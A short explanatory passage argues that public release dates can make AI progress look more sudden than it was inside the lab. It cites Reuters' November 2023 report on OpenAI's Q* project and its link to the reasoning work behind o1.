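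Release dates can also make a change look more sudden than it was inside the lab. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems, and later linked it to the reasoning work that preceded o1. OpenAI's researchers seem to have seen the method improve for at least ten months before customers could use it.
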